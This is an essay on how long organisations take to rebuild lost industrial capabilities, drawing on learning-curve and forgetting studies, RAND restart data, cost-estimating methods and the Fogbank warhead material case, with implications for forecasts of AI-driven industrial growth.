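# How long it takes to rebuild lost industrial capabilities, and what this implies for AI

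## What it means to lose an industrial capability, and how recovery is timed

An industrial capability is the combination of people, records, tools, plant, suppliers and permissions that lets an organisation make a product to specification. Countries and companies regularly give them up, often because orders stop or a cheaper source appears. Sometimes they want the product again years later but cannot simply resume production, because the workers have retired, a supplier has closed or the building has a new tenant. Defence planners and historians of technology have tried to find out how long rebuilding takes and what the time is spent on.

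How long recovery takes also bears on forecasts about AI. According to the essay *The Industrial Explosion*, AI systems that direct human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and robot factories could later copy themselves about once a year. That growth would require building industries in which nobody has experience. There is little direct evidence of how fast this could happen, but some organisations have had to relearn how to make a product, and their schedules are among the few measurements of how long it takes to regain industrial know-how. The comparison is rough, because an organisation recovering an old product already knows the product can be made and usually has some drawings.

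### The parts of a capability

The US government needs a working definition of industrial capability because it sometimes pays to preserve a supplier's skills. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base Assessments* (2014), an instruction to procurement staff, lists skills and knowledge, processes, facilities and equipment. A handbook from the same department (1996) distinguishes a capability from the company that holds it. A capability can survive a firm's bankruptcy if the machines and best people move to a competitor, and a prosperous firm can lose one when the last employee who knows how to make a certain part leaves. The handbook also distinguishes capability from capacity, the volume that a plant could produce. A manufacturer that closes two of its three lines has lost capacity, but it can still make the product.

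An industrial capability also depends on suppliers and permissions. An imaginary foundry that casts valve bodies for power stations can serve as an example. Its people are the moulders, furnace operators and inspectors. Its records are the drawings, heat-treatment schedules and old test results. Its tools are the patterns and gauges, and its plant is the building, the furnaces and the power connection. The foundry also needs a supplier of the right grade of alloy, an emissions permit, and the customer's certificate that its castings meet the specification. That certificate comes from qualification, the testing that shows that a product or process meets the specification. A foundry that has been shut for years may have to go through qualification again.

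These parts take different amounts of time to rebuild. A company can buy a standard furnace in months, but it can't hire an inspector with twenty years' experience on a particular casting if none is still working. Some of the work can be done in parallel, so the length of a recovery depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Depending on the case, that chain may include training workers or getting a building permit.

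### Knowledge that people carry

A bread recipe gives weights, times and an oven temperature, which are explicit knowledge that anyone can copy and store. It also tells the cook to knead until the dough feels right, but a reader who has never handled dough cannot learn that feel from the page. The feel is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot.

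MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used this distinction to argue that technology can be lost, contrary to the usual view that it only accumulates. Explicit knowledge stored in enough libraries will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, they argued, but tacit knowledge passes from person to person, mostly by working together. Skills decay without practice and can die out if no new generation learns them. Someone who later wants the product back cannot just copy the old work, because the surviving instructions were never complete. That person has to rediscover what the instructions left out, and there is no general reason why this should be easier the second time. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that a long enough halt, something like two generations, would partly "uninvent" even nuclear weapons, and that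 later work would look more like reinvention than copying.

They also noted that some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the Old Stone Age skill of making stone tools. Nobody can fully check this, because the archaeologists may have invented a different skill that produces similar tools. Industry has the same problem whenever a plant remakes an old product, and in practice it treats the skill as recovered if the product passes the customer's tests.

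Much of the evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, which covered only unclassified matters. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted the study almost unchanged. The interviewees described weapons design as a craft that relied on judgement as well as theory and computer models. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Senior designers passed on their judgement face to face. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". One interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the whole United States in the late 1980s, a group that ordinary retirement could empty within a working lifetime.

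Loss of judgement can also go unnoticed while work is paused, because no new results contradict people's calculations. The United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Older staff recalled that colleagues came to trust their calculations more during the pause, especially after some experienced people had left. A test after the pause then revealed a serious underestimate.

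As a second check, MacKenzie and Spinardi looked at countries that had tried to copy an existing design. The American programme took three years from its start to its first test (1942 to 1945). By their dating, the Soviet programme took four years, with a detailed description from a spy, and the British programme took five, with people who had worked on the American project. Copying was evidently not quick, but these times are weaker evidence about know-how than they seem, because each country also had to build the plants that produced the materials, which took far more money and staff than the design work. The American programme also had wartime priority.

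MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge other weaknesses in their evidence. Some of the testimony came from people who were arguing against a ban on testing and had an interest in describing their own judgement as irreplaceable. The people who testified also worked on unusually demanding products, which leave less room for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi also give three reasons not to expect a complete reinvention: people who know that a task is feasible work on it with more confidence and focus, neighbouring industries may still have some of the missing skills, and a newcomer might find a shorter route than existing programmes took. The evidence supports a fairly modest claim, that documents alone are often not enough and that rebuilding the missing knowledge takes practice. It does not show how many years that takes for an ordinary industrial product.

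Losing a capability means losing more than skill. One account lists the problems a plant faces when it remakes an old item: different people do the work, batches of material vary, some materials are no longer sold, vendors close, and new health and safety rules forbid a substance or a process. The best-known case in which both records and memory fell short is Fogbank, a material for American warheads that the government struggled to make again after a long break.

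### Four dates, and several answers

The measured length of a recovery depends on which dates are chosen as its start and end. Four dates matter: when production ends, when someone with money orders a restart, when the customer accepts the first unit (the first item made after the restart that passes the customer's tests), and when the line reaches full rate, its planned steady output. Full rate often comes years after the first accepted unit.

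Suppose a plant closes in 1990. The government orders a restart in 2005, the customer accepts the first unit in 2012, and the line reaches full rate in 2018. The recovery took 7, 13, 22 or 28 years, depending on whether the count starts at the closure or the restart order, and whether it ends at the first accepted unit or at full rate.

| Counting from | Until | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Restart ordered (2005) | First accepted unit (2012) | 7 |
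| Restart ordered (2005) | Full rate (2018) | 13 |
| Production ends (1990) | First accepted unit (2012) | 22 |
| Production ends (1990) | Full rate (2018) | 28 |

The largest figure is four times the smallest, though all of them describe the same plant. For the first fifteen years, nobody was trying to restart production. People retired and suppliers closed during that time, which made recovery harder, but the length of the gap doesn't measure how hard recovery was. Recovery time therefore means the time from the decision to restart until the first accepted unit, unless the text gives other end points. In this example, it is seven years. The time to full rate needs its own figure, because a line can produce one good unit while still rejecting most of what it makes. This is particularly important for arguments about economic growth, which depends on volume.

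In *Reconstituting a Production Capability*, a study by the research institute RAND, Birkler, Large and colleagues (1993) gathered data on eleven American aircraft, helicopter and missile programmes, seven of which had restarted after a production break. For each programme they sought three separate figures: the time from the go-ahead for development to the first delivery in the original run, the time from the restart contract to the first new delivery, and the gap between the last old delivery and the first new one. For major aircraft, the restart took about three years from contract to first delivery, a year or two less than the original programmes had needed.

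Although the second time was somewhat easier, these cases are not good evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi, because the skill had not died out. Birkler and colleagues warned that they had no information on restarts without the original developer and producer, and that in all their cases the firms could still hire trained or easily trainable workers. They also remarked that three years is about the usual lead time for the slowest components of such aircraft, so the figure may reflect the wait for parts more than any relearning.

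Comparing restart times with different end points can produce a false finding. The Department of Defense handbook estimates that a completely cold production base for the Abrams tank would need roughly 56 months to reach its full surge rate, the higher output that planners want in an emergency. The three-year average for aircraft runs only to the first delivery, so the two numbers do not show which restart is slower.

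Restarts can be hard to time, even for careful researchers. Lockheed's Jetstar, a light transport aircraft, had two breaks in production, and Birkler and colleagues could not establish a date equivalent to a restart contract for either break. The B-1 bomber had never reached true production before its cancellation, so its "restart" included a good deal of development that the first programme had left undone. Official histories can also obscure the start date when studies and preliminary funding precede the formal order by years, so a recovery sometimes appears short only because it was timed from a late date.

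### Lost, idle or unwanted

An industrial capability is idle when a firm has stopped using it but could start again without relearning the work. Lockheed's capability to build the Jetstar was idle during the first of two production breaks, a deliberate pause of thirteen months in which the firm adjusted its inventory. A capability is lost when at least one necessary part has gone and the organisation must recreate it.

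In the Department of Defense handbook's test, managers ask whether they could keep or re-establish a skilled workforce, a proven process, and usable equipment and material. If they can do all of this, a lapse in production will probably not destroy the capability. To judge this, they ask how few top-skilled workers the line has ever needed, whether another firm has ever worked successfully from the drawings, and whether the line has stopped before and what happened when it restarted.

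On this test the Department expected most capabilities to survive a break, because complicated production tends to need good documentation, automation and tight statistical control. In one sector it studied, three large contractors built very different versions of the same kind of product, and the analysts judged that any of them could have built the others' versions. The Department thought only a few capabilities are such "intricate combinations of science and art" that they must run continuously. Elsewhere the handbook says that mixing solid rocket fuel depends on skills that are hard to document.

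This view is much more optimistic than MacKenzie and Spinardi's, and the Department had an incentive to hold it. Its procurement budget had fallen by 67 per cent in real terms between 1985 and 1995, and the handbook was meant to keep managers from spending money on suppliers who did not need rescuing. The judgement about the three contractors was also untested analysis, since nobody had made them swap products. Still, the two positions are compatible if lost skill is a serious problem in a minority of trades and a minor one elsewhere, though it is hard to know in advance which trades are in that minority.

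Preparation can move a capability from one category towards the other. In a "smart shutdown" the owner stops production but stores the tooling, keeps a register of people with rare skills, films the work and stockpiles critical parts. For the Abrams tank, planners estimated that such steps could cut the recovery time from 56 months to perhaps 36. Both numbers are forecasts that were not tested on the tank line.

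Some lost capabilities are for products that nobody wants again. In the mid-1990s the Navy was about to stop buying its torpedo and expected no full production for at least ten years. It considered spending $15 million on a smart shutdown but decided against it, because the next torpedoes would be very different and use few of the existing processes. If the Navy later could not build the old model, the inability would be real but a poor example of industrial decline. Such cases are common. Birkler and colleagues screened 115 American weapon systems for signs that someone might one day want to restart production, and only about 30 per cent qualified.

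A forty-year gap in a machine's production is weak evidence that restarting is difficult until we know whether anyone tried. The documented restarts probably also make recovery look slower than it usually is, because those that overran by years attract auditors and historians, while easy ones seldom become case studies. Birkler and colleagues mention, for example, that plants for small munitions close and reopen routinely.

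## How fast production skill fades, and what a break costs

A production line can cost more to run after a stoppage than before it, even if its tools are in place and most of its workers are still available. To price the difference, analysts start from the learning curve, the regular fall in labour or cost per unit as a factory makes more units. They then estimate how much of that improvement the factory lost during the stoppage.

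### The learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour, materials and overheads needed for an aircraft fell steadily as the number built grew. Wright was careful not to call this a learning curve, as Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out, although military planners had been working with the idea of organisational learning for at least a decade. The usual formula appears in GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production*, a chapter of the US Government Accountability Office's guide to estimating costs:

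Y = A × X^b, where b = ln(slope) / ln(2)

Y is the cost of unit number X, and A is the cost of unit 1. The slope is the share of the cost that remains each time the number of units doubles. On a 90 per cent curve, the exponent b is about −0.152. If unit 1 takes 10,000 hours, unit 2 takes 9,000, unit 4 takes 8,100, unit 8 takes 7,290 and unit 16 takes 6,561. Most of the saving comes early. Wright's aircraft followed a steeper curve of about 80 per cent, on which unit 16 would take 4,096 hours.

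The formula does not explain why hours per unit fall. Workers may get better at their tasks, but managers may also buy better machines or accept worse quality. GAO's fuller version multiplies the cost by a second term, Q^r, for the rate of production, since a faster line spreads its fixed costs over more units. The cause of the decline in hours matters when production stops, because workers who leave take their skill with them, while new machines stay.

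Organisations lose what they learned by producing over time, which economists call organisational forgetting. Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, lists some of the reasons: people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete and contacts between colleagues lapse. If X counts every unit ever made, however, experience never fades, so a factory that built 500 units and then closed for ten years would resume at the cost of unit 501, which is hard to believe.

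Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, introduced a version of the curve that allows for it. They replaced the count of units with a stock of experience, E, which shrinks a little every month and grows with output:

E this month = δ × E last month + units made last month

Labour per unit = A × E^β

The retention rate δ is the share of experience that survives a month, and β corresponds to b in the simpler formula. Recent production counts for more than old production unless δ is 1, in which case nothing fades and the formula reduces to the old learning curve. When δ is below 1, a factory that makes q units every month cannot build up experience equivalent to more than q / (1 − δ) units, because at that level it loses as much experience each month as it gains. For example, if δ is 0.96 and the factory makes two units a month,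 its experience levels off at the equivalent of 50 units.

### Lockheed's airliner

Forgetting is hard to detect when production is steady, because slow learning with no forgetting fits the data about as well as faster learning with some forgetting. It is easier to detect when output rose and fell, as it did for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built about 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984, as few as 4 in one year and as many as 42 in another. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the company's direct labour hours for 238 individual planes.

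The early planes followed a standard learning curve. Labour per plane fell to 226,000 hours at plane 112, in the fifth year of production, about one-sixth of the hours the first plane took. It then rose to a second peak at plane 181, in March 1980. A learning curve fitted to the first 112 planes gives a 30 per cent saving in labour for each doubling of cumulative output. Fitting the curve to all the planes reduces the estimated saving to 18 per cent and misses the later rise.

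Labour per plane peaked after output had recovered, which fits forgetting better than two other explanations Benkard considered. The machinists' union went on strike for the last three months of 1977, but production was already very low then, and the peak came more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept underused workers on the payroll during the slump, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell, and often could not get the same people back when orders returned. The union contract added to the disruption by letting senior workers move into vacancies, or take the jobs of junior colleagues during layoffs. A single opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

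Benkard added a retention rate to the learning curve, which cut the unexplained variation to roughly a fifth of its former size. The best estimate was that a firm keeps 96 per cent of its experience from one month to the next. At that rate, 61 per cent remains after a year and half remains after about 17 months.

Labour depends on experience through the exponent β, which Benkard put at about −0.63. By this equation, a firm that made nothing for a year would lose 39 per cent of its experience and need about 36 per cent more labour on its next plane. After six months, it would need about 17 per cent more. Both labour figures are extrapolations, since the L-1011 line slowed down but never closed for a whole year.

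The equation also implies that a fast production run takes fewer hours per plane than a slow one of the same length. Benkard calculated that if Lockheed had built a single model at a steady rate, the planes would have taken an average of about 374,000 hours each at 20 a year and about 325,000 at 40 a year. The actual average was about 382,000.

Experience also carried over only partly to a similar product. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo hold and galley. It shared a production line with the standard model, but only about 70 per cent of the experience applied to it, so the first one took about 25 per cent more labour than another standard plane would have. Benkard treated 70 per cent as an upper limit on what might carry over between entirely different aircraft, although this was the study's least stable estimate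 and reached 79 per cent in some versions. If the limit is about right, staff from a neighbouring industry would give a new one a useful start, but they would have much less than full experience.

*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski that disputes the main result. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor. The three looked first at strikes, when production workers are away but supervisors and managers keep the line running. On both the MD-80 and the L-1011, costs rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. The economists concluded that individual workers had forgotten a little and the organisation hardly anything.

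This is weak evidence about layoffs, because strikers usually return to their own jobs within weeks or months. The economists' other argument weakens Benkard's estimate more. They built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, shortages of parts, and the parts that airlines demanded from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones. The model matched actual costs closely without including organisational forgetting. Suppliers are likely to fall behind when a manufacturer speeds up again, so shortages could have raised Lockheed's labour hours in exactly the years that Benkard attributed to forgetting. But the economists had no data on shortages for the L-1011 and used a proxy. Retention at Lockheed was probably higher than 0.96 a month, but nobody has shown by how much. A firm planning a restart needs to know which explanation is right, because it can train workers itself but may have to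 wait for parts.

### The Liberty ship dispute

The other much-studied case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War. Sixteen American shipyards delivered 2,580 of them in four years, the largest production run of any ship design up to that time. At Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million labour hours and the last about 475,000. Economists came to regard the programme as an unusually clean experiment in learning by doing, because the design hardly changed and the yards seemed to have fixed equipment.

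Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the wartime shipyards and concluded that knowledge gained in production "depreciates rapidly". Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the US National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships each yard built. The new estimates of forgetting were "much smaller than previously reported, and may well be zero".

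*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay, quotes a 2025 book in which the physicist César Hidalgo says that the 1990 study found losses of 15 to 25 per cent a month and that Thompson lowered them to 3 to 6 per cent. Hidalgo infers that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That holds only at the top of the lower range, because at 3 per cent a month it would take nearly two years. Thompson's abstract doesn't give this range, and its conclusion is consistent with no forgetting at all. Benkard's estimate of 4 per cent falls within the range, but it comes from airliner production.

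| Monthly loss | Share of experience left after a year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 2.4 months |
| 15% | 14% | 4.3 months |
| 6% | 48% | 11 months |
| 4% (Benkard) | 61% | 17 months |
| 3% | 69% | 23 months |
| 0% | 100% | never |

The shipbuilders had also learned less in the first place than earlier studies estimated. Those studies measured the yards' equipment by the number of ways, the berths where workers assemble a hull, and that number barely changed. But *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) found that the US Maritime Commission, which ordered the ships, kept paying for better facilities. Its first two approvals for Calship came to about $9 million, only a third of the eventual total. It approved $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings and welding equipment after the yard had laid nineteen keels, and another $1.9 million after fifty keels,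 mainly for cranes that could lift larger sections. Because equipment and total output grew together, earlier researchers attributed gains from the equipment to experience.

Some of the first ships had also been slow to build because Calship was still constructing the yard around them. Thompson estimated that low labour productivity on roughly the first dozen ships could account for perhaps half of the wartime improvement. Quality also fell. Incentive pay rewarded fast work, some welding was defective, and more than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures. The faster crews worked on a ship, the more likely it was to crack. After Thompson allowed for all these factors at Calship, almost none of the improvement was left to attribute to learning.

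Experience may still have taught managers which equipment to buy, in which case the new cranes were themselves a product of learning. Thompson answered that the big investments followed unexpected orders. On 16 January 1942, for example, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships, and the Commission approved the $2.8 million the same day. But the Commission's vice-chairman, Vice Admiral Vickery, told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted", and he also toured the yards telling each what the others did better. That looks like learning, even if much of it ended up in the equipment. The published version of the study, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001), is more cautious. It describes the estimated rate of learning as sensitive to the data on equipment and attributes only part of the productivity gain to lower quality.

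On this more cautious reading, the shipyards did learn something, but less than the fall in hours suggests, and the 1990 study's finding of rapid forgetting is doubtful.

### Workers or plant

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) gives more direct evidence of where production knowledge sits. It tracks nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant over one model year. The company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the line and put its workers into teams, so in many ways the plant was starting again. Machines and workers logged each car's defects on the line. In mid-August the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10.

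Seven weeks after the first shift began production, the company added a second shift of new workers, who trained by watching the first shift for a week. The second shift's defect rate was slightly lower than the first's from the start, and over the year it averaged 5 to 10 per cent lower. If the skill had belonged mainly to individual workers, the new shift should have repeated the first shift's early mistakes. The same workstations also tended to cause trouble on both shifts, and even large swings in absenteeism changed defect rates only modestly. Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the knowledge had become part of the plant and its organisation.

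New products caused much more difficulty than new people. When the plant introduced two variants of the car, each began with many defects, even though the workers had months of practice by then. One variant needed four weeks to catch up with the original model. The other still averaged about 16 defects per car in the last twelve weeks of the year, twice as many as the other two models. While workers were getting used to that variant, defects on the original model rose by nearly 30 per cent.

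Levitt and colleagues estimated that the plant lost 3 to 7 per cent of its experience each week, several times Benkard's rate. But adding forgetting hardly improved the fit of their equation, so the estimate deserves little weight.

Other organisations seem to forget very little. Using seven years of project data from one architectural-engineering firm, *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss of knowledge and a rate of learning that rose with experience. Such a firm mostly produces drawings and calculations, which may help it retain knowledge, but data from one firm cannot establish this. Benkard noted that the industries in which economists had reported forgetting (aircraft, ships and service franchises) all depend heavily on labour and individual skill, and have high staff turnover. He suggested that these features might explain the forgetting,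 but did not test this.

Lockheed moved production of its P-3 naval patrol aircraft twice. According to a note in Benkard's study, the first move came in the middle of production and was disastrous for the programme, while the second came between two production runs and did little harm. The note gives no figures, but it suggests that know-how does not depend entirely on the plant and can survive a move if the firm makes it between production runs.

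The car plant's second shift needed only a week of training, but it joined a working line with experienced people at every station. Its success is therefore weak evidence about a plant that has lost its whole workforce. It does suggest that an owner who keeps the line, the equipment and a core of experienced staff can replace many of the other workers without starting over.

### Putting a price on a break

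Few firms have the data to estimate their own retention rate. For a planned or recent stoppage, cost analysts often use a method that George Anderlohr published in *Industrial Engineering* magazine in 1969. An analyst judges how much learning the line has lost in each of five categories, weights each category, and adds up the results.

A firm loses personnel learning when it lays off workers or moves them elsewhere. Supervisory learning suffers because a smaller workforce needs fewer supervisors, and those who remain may not know the job. Continuity of production covers the physical line, which the firm may have moved or need to rearrange for new workers. Tools can get damaged, go missing or wear out during the break. Methods usually survive best if the firm wrote them down, but it may have to revise them for new tools.

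GAO illustrates the method with a six-month break:

| Category | Weight | Learning lost in the category | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 30% | 51% | 15.3% |
| Supervision | 20% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Continuity of production | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| Tooling | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Methods | 15% | 7% | 1.05% |
| Total | 100% | | 30.9% |

In this teaching example, people and supervision account for more than 60 per cent of the loss, and tooling and methods together for about 6 per cent. The numbers in a real case also come from expert judgement, and Gillespie and Hamilton (2011) warn in *A Closed-Form Solution for the Production-Break Retrograde Method* that the total is accurate to at most one or two significant digits.

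The analyst converts the percentage into hours with the retrograde method, which moves the line back up its learning curve to an earlier unit that took more hours. Suppose unit 1 took 10,000 hours, the line follows a 90 per cent curve, and production stopped for six months after ten units.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 10,000 |
| Unit 10, the last before the break | 7,047 |
| Learning achieved (unit 1 minus unit 10) | 2,953 |
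| Learning lost (30.9% of 2,953) | 912 |
| Unit 11 if there had been no break | 6,946 |
| Unit 11 after the break (6,946 + 912) | 7,858 |

Unit 5 took 7,830 hours, which is close to 7,860, so the analyst treats the first unit after the break as another unit 5, the next as another unit 6, and so on. The line loses six units of learning and reaches 6,946 hours only at unit 17. The first ten units after the restart take about 5,500 more hours of labour, or 8 per cent more, than without the break.

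The calculation treats the penalty as a share of the learning achieved, as Gillespie and Hamilton do. GAO's wording is looser. It adds "the 30.9 percent penalty" to the cost of unit 11, which could mean 30.9 per cent of that unit's own cost. Unit 11 would then take about 9,090 hours, and the line would go back to about unit 2. GAO also describes the loss as a reduction in efficiency of almost 31 per cent, but if the penalty is a share of the learning, the hours for unit 11 rise by only 13 per cent.

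Gillespie and Hamilton combined the steps into one equation:

m = F − [F^b + L × (1 − (F − 1)^b)]^(1/b)

Here m is the number of units of progress lost, F is the number of the first unit after the break, and L is the share of learning lost. The cost of unit 1 cancels out, so an analyst can calculate m without knowing what any unit cost.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that the loss depends on the amount learned. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, 31 paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to take apart and reassemble a mechanical device, then repeated the task after gaps of up to 114 days. How much they had improved before the gap and how long it lasted explained 71 per cent of the variation in the time they lost. But the sample was small, a few hours' practice is very different from work on a production line, and the gaps were shorter than the six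 months in GAO's example.

### Why the curves cannot cover decades

Benkard's equation gives absurd results for very long closures. Suppose a firm has experience worth 80 planes and keeps 96% of it each month. After about nine years without production, its experience would be worth a single plane, and the next aircraft would take as much labour as the first. After twenty years, the equation gives about thirty times as much labour as the first plane, even though a firm that still had some of the drawings should do no worse than one with no experience at all.

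The retrograde method avoids this error because the penalty cannot exceed the learning achieved, so even a total loss only returns the line to about unit 1. That limit can be too low, because a plant that closed thirty years ago may no longer have the design team, working suppliers or customer ready to test the product that it had when it built unit 1. Anderlohr's five categories leave out suppliers, permits and qualification because the method was meant for gaps between orders for identical units.

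Both methods are also poorly suited to long closures, because they estimate how much extra labour the next units will take and assume the firm can still make them. After a long closure, a firm may spend most of its recovery time finding a supplier or working out a forgotten step before production restarts. The data behind the curves come from organisations that stayed in business, where experienced people remained to train new ones. Enough of those people may remain after a break of a few months or even a few years, but after several decades most will have retired or died.

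## Fogbank and the records that left out what mattered

In 2000, the US government needed the warhead material Fogbank again after a long halt in production. The material's composition, purpose and manufacture are classified, so the public evidence consists of dates, budgets and official explanations. Most of it comes from GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit of two programmes to refurbish old weapons.

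One of the programmes was to refurbish the W76, a warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the warheads, wanted to keep the W76 in service for another 20 to 30 years and planned to finish the first refurbished warhead in September 2007.

From the start, NNSA ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. Almost all the people who made the material in the 1980s had since retired or left, and they had kept few records of the process. The production facilities, at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had shut in the 1990s. The government had dismantled everything except a small pilot plant that had made test quantities.

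### Three safeguards

NNSA planned three precautions. It would build a new plant early, so that staff had time to relearn the process before full production. Staff would practise in the pilot plant during construction. It would also develop an alternate material that was easier to make, in case Fogbank was not ready in time.

NNSA dropped the alternate almost at once. Computer models at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was responsible for the nuclear part of the warhead, could not show conclusively that the substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank. The Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests, which the United States had stopped in 1992. These objections were reasonable, but NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had made it before. In its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment, NNSA called the assumption "we did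 it before so we can do it again" often wrong. The W87 work had been about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, partly because the production complex had deteriorated.

Staff used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, when the money ran out because NNSA had moved funds from the W76 to work with higher priority at the time, including the W87 and the B61 bomb. In 2004, expecting the new plant to open late, NNSA paid for more pilot work. Staff found that certain techniques strongly affected product quality, and they adjusted the process. They still did fewer trials than NNSA had planned, and GAO concluded that the agency had missed chances to understand the process before the new plant opened.

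The new plant caused the most trouble. NNSA judged that two years would be enough to test and perfect the process, set March 2005 as the opening date, and worked backward to schedule design and construction, leaving no margin for delay. Nobody had built a new manufacturing facility at Y-12 for 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate instruments. The contractor and NNSA also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied and what they required. Late in the project, NNSA told the contractor to follow stricter rules for nuclear facilities, which required, among other things, equipment that could withstand earthquakes and bad weather.

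The W76 programme manager had no authority to settle the dispute, because the people in charge of construction reported to a different office. The manager took the problem to headquarters as soon as the March 2005 date passed, but headquarters did not resolve it. The plant opened about a year late, so staff had one year to relearn the process instead of two.

### The faulty batches and the bill

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA discovered problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and production plants. It also returned to the alternate material, because improved computer models gave it more confidence in a substitute. NNSA still missed the deadline and postponed the first warhead to September 2008.

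GAO put the overrun at $69 million:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing the alternate material | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant ready | $24 million |
| Total | $69 million |

Less than a third of the $69 million overrun went on fixing Fogbank. The largest item was keeping the Pantex plant in Texas on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would keep the skills needed to assemble the warheads. The $92 million total that is sometimes given counts the alternate material twice. The $69 million leaves out the new plant and the work that NNSA had always expected to do, so it does not measure the cost of recovering the capability. The overrun was small compared with the cost of the whole programme, which NNSA then expected to be about $3.1 billion.

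The delay also affected the Navy, which had planned to start putting refurbished warheads on submarines in April 2008. Instead, it had to replace ageing parts in the old warheads, and it moved the start to April 2009. NNSA planned to catch up by producing more warheads each year, but its production officials warned that they might not manage this without extra resources.

NNSA later announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The date comes from the agency itself, but other evidence is consistent with it. Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008) reported that workers at Y-12 had completed the first set of refurbished W76 parts by August 2008, after a delay of more than a year. Officials still would not confirm that Fogbank had caused the delay.

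It is much less clear when the warhead itself was finished. GAO dated the first refurbished W76 to September 2008, and in February 2009 NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted it into the stockpile. In May, the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* quoted a Navy spokesman on how many refurbished warheads had arrived: "The answer is none." An engineer at Pantex told the newspaper that the warhead was still in pieces. NNSA's spokesman, Damien LaVera, defended the February announcement by saying that the warhead was technically part of the stockpile because a federal council had accepted its final design.

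By then, something other than Fogbank was probably causing the delay. LaVera said that NNSA had resolved every issue with Fogbank and was still examining possible minor defects in the system that arms and fires the warhead. The arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis explained in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* that he had suspected the same system. NNSA expected to deliver the first warheads in late autumn 2009.

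Recovering Fogbank took about eight years, from the start of the programme in 2000 to the first good production in spring 2008. Counting to the planned delivery to the Navy gives more than nine years, but the extra time seems to have little to do with Fogbank.

A chemical spill closed the new plant on 16 December 2014, and in January 2015 NNSA had no date for restarting it (Jacobson, *At Oak Ridge*, 2015). The warhead programme seems to have continued despite the closure. In June 2016 the admiral in charge of the Navy's side of the work said it was about 70 per cent complete and "on schedule and on cost" (ExchangeMonitor, *Navy SSP Chief*, 2016).

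### The missing impurity

In 2009, Los Alamos published an explanation of the faulty batches, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, identifies an impurity as the key to that explanation.

The original product contained an impurity that it needed. Its makers did not know this, so they never specified the impurity, tested for it or controlled it. By the time of the restart, suppliers or staff were cleaning the inputs with a different method that removed more of the impurity, which left the product too pure. Engineers spent months trying to understand why their material performed badly, according to *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016), an editorial for software developers. Once they had found the cause, they deliberately put the impurity back.

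A baker could run into the same kind of problem. Suppose a bakery in a town with hard water carefully writes down its bread recipe, including the weight of the water. Fifty years later, another bakery follows the recipe with filtered water. The dough comes out slack because it lacks the minerals in hard water, which make dough firmer. The recipe is accurate, but the first baker had no reason to write down the minerals, because the tap had always supplied them.

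Better record-keeping in the 1980s would have helped NNSA in other ways, but a perfect copy of the instructions would probably not have prevented this failure. People write down the steps and quantities they believe matter. They leave out conditions that never vary, and they cannot record a cause they have not discovered. These omissions do no harm while the conditions hold, but during a long break suppliers, equipment and standards have time to change, and even an improvement such as cleaner inputs can spoil the product.

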